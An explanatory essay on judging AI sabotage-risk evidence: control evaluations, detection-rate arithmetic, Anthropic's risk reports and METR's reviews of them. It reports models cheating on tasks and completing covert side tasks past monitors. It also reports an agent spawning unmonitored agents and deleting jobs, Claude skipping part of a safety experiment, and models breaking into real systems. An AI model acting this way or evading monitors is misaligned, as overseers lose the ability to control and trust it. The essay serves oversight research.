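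A quiet deployment is much weaker evidence, since some attacks may have gone unnoticed. Suppose the company initially sees a 5% chance that its agent will slip three harmful changes past the safeguards in six months, and otherwise expects none. If later audits find each harmful change with a probability of 10%, they will miss all three 0.9³ = 73% of the time. After six months without a detected incident, the chance that the agent has made the three changes is

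(0.05 × 0.73) / (0.05 × 0.73 + 0.95) ≈ 3.7%.

The clean record has barely reduced the company's original 5%. If the audits found each harmful change 90% of the time, they would miss all three once in 1,000 cases, and the same clean record would reduce the 5% to about 0.005%.

How much a clean record shows therefore depends on the detection rate, which the company can estimate by planting dummy attacks in the live review queue and withdrawing any that a reviewer approves. If reviewers and auditors catch 45 of 50 dummies, the company has some reason to trust that the changes they don't flag are harmless. The estimate applies only to harmful changes that resemble the dummies, and a capable agent might find a kind of attack that the company didn't anticipate.

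## How developers and outside reviewers have judged such evidence

Real decisions about internal use are much more complicated than the invented company's, which involves one agent, one kind of harmful event and a fixed list of permissions. Anthropic's staff use its models for research, training, security and safeguards, sometimes with nobody watching each step, and no single test covers all of that work. Anthropic has published three main reports on whether its models might sabotage the company or others, and their conclusions depend more on evidence about the models' goals and limitations than on a measured failure rate for the safeguards.

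Anthropic (2025) wrote the earliest of these reports, on Claude Opus 4, as a pilot. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described it as practice for obligations the company might face later. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. In August 2026 the company published a longer risk report that also covered Model 2, its unreleased internal model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and criticises that report at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

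| Stage | Pilot, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Partly done: nine routes to harm, with the risk stated in words | Partly done: eight routes and a list of events that would undermine the argument | Partly done: eight routes and detailed definitions of misalignment |
| Test environment | Partly done: artificial tests | Partly done: artificial tests, some with real tools and descriptions of internal work | Partly done: artificial tests of covert abilities |
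| Stand-in model | Used only to test the audit of the model's goals | The model itself, prompted but not fine-tuned for sabotage | The models themselves; a METR researcher also attacked the monitoring |
| Running and scoring | Evidence about the monitors went privately to METR | Success rates on artificial tasks; no end-to-end test of the monitors | Detection rates for parts of the monitoring |
| Extrapolation | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement |

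### What METR found in the 2025 pilot

Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across sessions. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low but not negligible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with that conclusion. METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that nobody had trained the model's written reasoning to look harmless. Anthropic initially replied that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

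This correction mattered because a model that has learned to keep bad motives out of its written reasoning will look innocent to anyone reading that reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 might also have learned to recognise tests without reasoning about them. METR therefore thought Anthropic was too confident in its assessment of the model's goals, although Opus 4's limited abilities made the problem less worrying.

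METR found some of the trials in which auditors had to find deliberately misaligned models unpersuasive. The models' bad behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, so success was weak evidence that auditors would find something rare or subtle. METR also could not tell how Anthropic had decided that sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would be complex. A reader who doesn't know what precautions the company takes can't judge how hard they would be to get around.

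METR's list of significant issues had fallen from six to three by the final version, and its list of minor issues from 17 to nine, partly because Anthropic had revised the report. METR wanted to check the company's answers against staff interviews but had done only one when it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the missing test of the safeguards

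In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated each of the eight routes on how often a model would have to misbehave, how complex its actions would have to be, and how much protection each obstacle offered. It rated monitoring and related safeguards as only weak protection on three routes: a rogue deployment that persists inside the company, widespread underperformance in safety research, and manipulation of government decisions. On the last two, its strongest protection was the model's apparent lack of inclination to misbehave.

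In its report, Anthropic mostly argues that P(attempt) is small, which is the assumption that a control evaluation avoids. If Anthropic is wrong about the model's goals, the report contains much less evidence about what would happen next.

In the test closest to a control evaluation, Opus 4.6 had to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to do only its main task. It succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in writing and a monitor could read that reasoning, and 16% of the time without written reasoning. Anthropic concluded that a model with similar abilities and a real hidden goal would be overwhelmingly likely to be caught.

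That conclusion depends on how many successes the model needs. If it must succeed five times in a row and the attempts are independent, the chance is 0.18⁵, or about one in 5,000. If one success is enough, the chance is 18%. The invented company, which needs a success rate of at most about one in a million, could not deploy an agent with such a result. Anthropic argues that a single catastrophic act would be far harder than the test tasks, and that catching even a handful of clear attempts would lead it to restrict the model. This is plausible, but the test did not measure it.

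Anthropic acknowledged several weaknesses. It had adjusted the prompts but had not fine-tuned the model for sabotage, so a better-prepared attacker might have done better. It had no human results for comparison. In a second test, which examined whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, Anthropic elicited the model's abilities so poorly that it had no confidence in the results. The company had evaluated its automatic monitors in some ways but had not tested them from end to end.

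METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, but is more critical of the evidence. METR expected further training to raise the model's score on the side tasks. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the score, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in the report's other experiments.

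METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its assessors. Anthropic had used many artificial scenarios without studying in depth how the model's awareness of being tested affected the results. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though its methods for the two models differed. None of this behaviour was close to catastrophic sabotage, but it suggested that the assessment could miss things.

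METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's evidence about the model's abilities. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But five had originally given more positive answers and changed them after the company followed up, which METR thought might have put pressure on them. METR also thought that such a survey was unlikely to catch dangerous new abilities reliably, and that researchers could still build tests hard enough to show what the model could not do.

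Anthropic was more careful in specifying when its argument would stop applying. The conditions include a score above 60% on the side-task test, a critical area of safety research in which no expert routinely reviews the model's work, and a risky deployment in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does. These are concrete enough to check, although the report doesn't derive the numbers from a tolerated level of risk. METR also wanted the argument to be reconsidered if a rival AI developer began using Claude on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

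METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let Anthropic remove sensitive information from the review and veto its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto. METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about the model's training, and says it wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

### A conclusion that METR did not accept

Anthropic's broader *Risk Report* (2026), from February, also covers the danger that AI could automate research and development. The company again concluded that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, finds that the argument does not adequately support that conclusion. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

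An inadequate argument that a risk is low is not evidence that the risk is high. But the review shows that METR does not automatically approve what it is sent, which gives its two earlier agreements more weight.

### Why Anthropic raised its rating in August 2026

In the August report, Anthropic broke the risk from misalignment into parts. For each kind of misalignment, it considered

risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented.

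A control evaluation could help to measure the last of these factors. Anthropic supported its estimates largely with verbal arguments, claiming, for example, that severe misalignment across many situations was "very unlikely".

Many of these claims share the premise that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the abilities they would need to undermine oversight without being noticed. Anthropic acknowledged that if this premise were false, many of its other claims would fail too. The multiplication is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the claims could fail together, just as two monitors could miss the same attacks.

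Anthropic also argued that a misaligned model would probably have to try more than once, and that staff would catch at least one attempt and respond. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being noticed, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one detection. But more attempts don't make detection more likely if the monitors can't recognise that kind of attack, and one attempt may be enough if the act is irreversible. Mowshowitz doubts the argument partly because Anthropic didn't notice that models in its own cybersecurity tests were breaking into real systems until it reviewed the old runs.

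Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", and attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations. In the August report, it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz would have chosen "medium", and points out that nobody has strictly defined these words. Because the ratings have no numbers attached, readers can't tell how much the risk has grown.

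The report also discloses failures in the company's own procedures:

- An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on very sensitive systems, where it started further unmonitored agents. Staff noticed because an agent accidentally deleted other people's jobs.
- Claude avoided part of a safety experiment that involved inventing new ways to make models misaligned. Staff discovered this three days later, when someone read through the notebook.
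- Automated graders had seen models' private reasoning during training, in 5.1% of the episodes used for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had previously believed that it had removed almost all sources of this problem.

METR's checklist had uncovered a similar problem with Opus 4's reasoning a year earlier. In the case of the agent on the sensitive systems, the specification did not match real use. Even a well-run control evaluation of monitored agents would have given no evidence about that agent.

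Anthropic now holds a formal review before it uses a new model internally. The review is much shorter than the full report, consists mostly of discussions among key staff, and relies largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. For Model 2, the company began with a limited deployment in places with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes the early review but suggests the main one should perhaps come before widespread internal use, since the danger may be greatest then.

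No outside body reviewed the August report at the request of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company. In April, Anthropic had given the trust the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's policy requires outside review only if a model is "highly capable" and the company judges that it has significantly redacted the report. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar.

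### METR's comparison of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed whether agents inside four companies could start a rogue deployment. METR chose this question itself, whereas a review of one company's argument can test only what that company chose to argue. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and drew on the companies' internal models and private information.

METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. Motive affects P(attempt), the probability that an agent would try. Means (what the agent can do) and opportunity (what its surroundings allow) affect whether an attempt would succeed. A company that doubts its evidence about motive can still reduce the risk by cutting the agent's permissions or watching more of its work, both of which reduce opportunity.

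METR's conclusion that small rogue deployments were plausible is more cautious than Anthropic's "very low" rating. The two are compatible, because a small rogue deployment that staff soon shut down would fall far short of a catastrophe.

In terms of the five stages, METR specified a threat and examined real deployments, which most tests in artificial environments cannot match. It did not produce a success rate for attacks on each company's safeguards, and it used judgement to reach a verdict from its evidence.

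METR called the exercise a pilot. It was not an audit, because the companies had the right to redact details and to withdraw. METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. That assurance is useful, but it covers only information that the companies gave to METR.

### Who should check the evidence

GovAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, have proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Such an evaluator could compare a test environment with the live systems, look for permissions missing from the specification, and check whether staff review alerts as carefully as assumed in the safety case. Charnock and colleagues call such arrangements "embedded assessments".

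In a small trial, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a model and attacking the company's monitoring. The researcher found weaknesses, though METR (2026) thinks they would be very hard for current models to exploit. This was closer to a control evaluation of real safeguards than the artificial side tasks were. But one person working for a few weeks produces only a handful of attacks, far too few to estimate a failure rate.

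Embedded evaluators would also depend on the company for access, and might grow reluctant to criticise the people they work with every day. An advance agreement on what they may see and publish would reduce their dependence. The company's right to veto METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report shows why the agreement has to cover publication.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases in training provide for written dissent and vetoes when people inside the company disagree. Later readers can see from a written dissent which step a colleague doubted, which a one-word rating would hide. A veto has a more immediate effect because it can stop work when the person responsible for the schedule is not convinced. Neither supplies missing evidence, and both work only if the people involved are informed and willing to use them.

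Training also makes the safety case harder to write. The model may become more capable after the company tests it, so a stand-in that was strong enough at the start of a run may be too weak by the end. The company needs new measurements during the run and a rule for when to pause.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risk that describes how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

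The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer would risk breaking it by claiming to have run a test that it didn't. But the law doesn't require a control evaluation, a numerical threshold or an outside reviewer's approval, so a company could comply by sending the state an honest summary of a weak assessment. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

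### Whether these documents can support a decision yet

Anthropic argues that it can rely on such reports without any single piece of evidence being conclusive. To succeed at sabotage, a model would need harmful goals, the ability to hide them, the skill to carry out a complex plan and enough luck to avoid every safeguard. If several imperfect kinds of evidence suggest that this combination is unlikely, the company can reasonably keep using the model while it improves its tests. METR's agreement with both sabotage reports supports this view, especially since METR had seen the redacted passages and listed its objections in detail.

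That agreement relied partly on evidence that a developer doesn't have before deployment. METR says it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. A company deciding whether to give a new model access to its systems for the first time has no such record. It can point to earlier models, but METR thought Opus 4.6 might differ too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's behaviour to provide strong assurance.

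The Opus 4.6 sabotage report and the August report also came too late to be the basis for the original decision to begin internal use. Anthropic's staff were using Opus 4.6 before its public release, and the company promised the sabotage report for shortly after the launch. The August report describes the situation a month before its publication. Both reports can still inform a decision to continue using a model, restrict it or change its safeguards.

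Critics see more value in what the reports disclose than in their conclusions. Mowshowitz had expected stronger arguments and became slightly less confident that the risk was low, but thought better of Anthropic for disclosing so many embarrassing failures. The external review of DeepMind's scheming safety case was also more useful for the gaps it identified than for any final verdict.

On the evidence so far, these documents give reasonable support for continuing to use a model of limited ability, with people closely involved and a record of earlier use. They give much weaker support for granting new permissions to a more capable model, because both the record and the argument from limited ability become less relevant. Anthropic said in its February report that its case for ruling out dangerous autonomy was "more tenuous than for any previous model". The next model was a much larger step,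 and the company could not assume that the same argument would apply to it.
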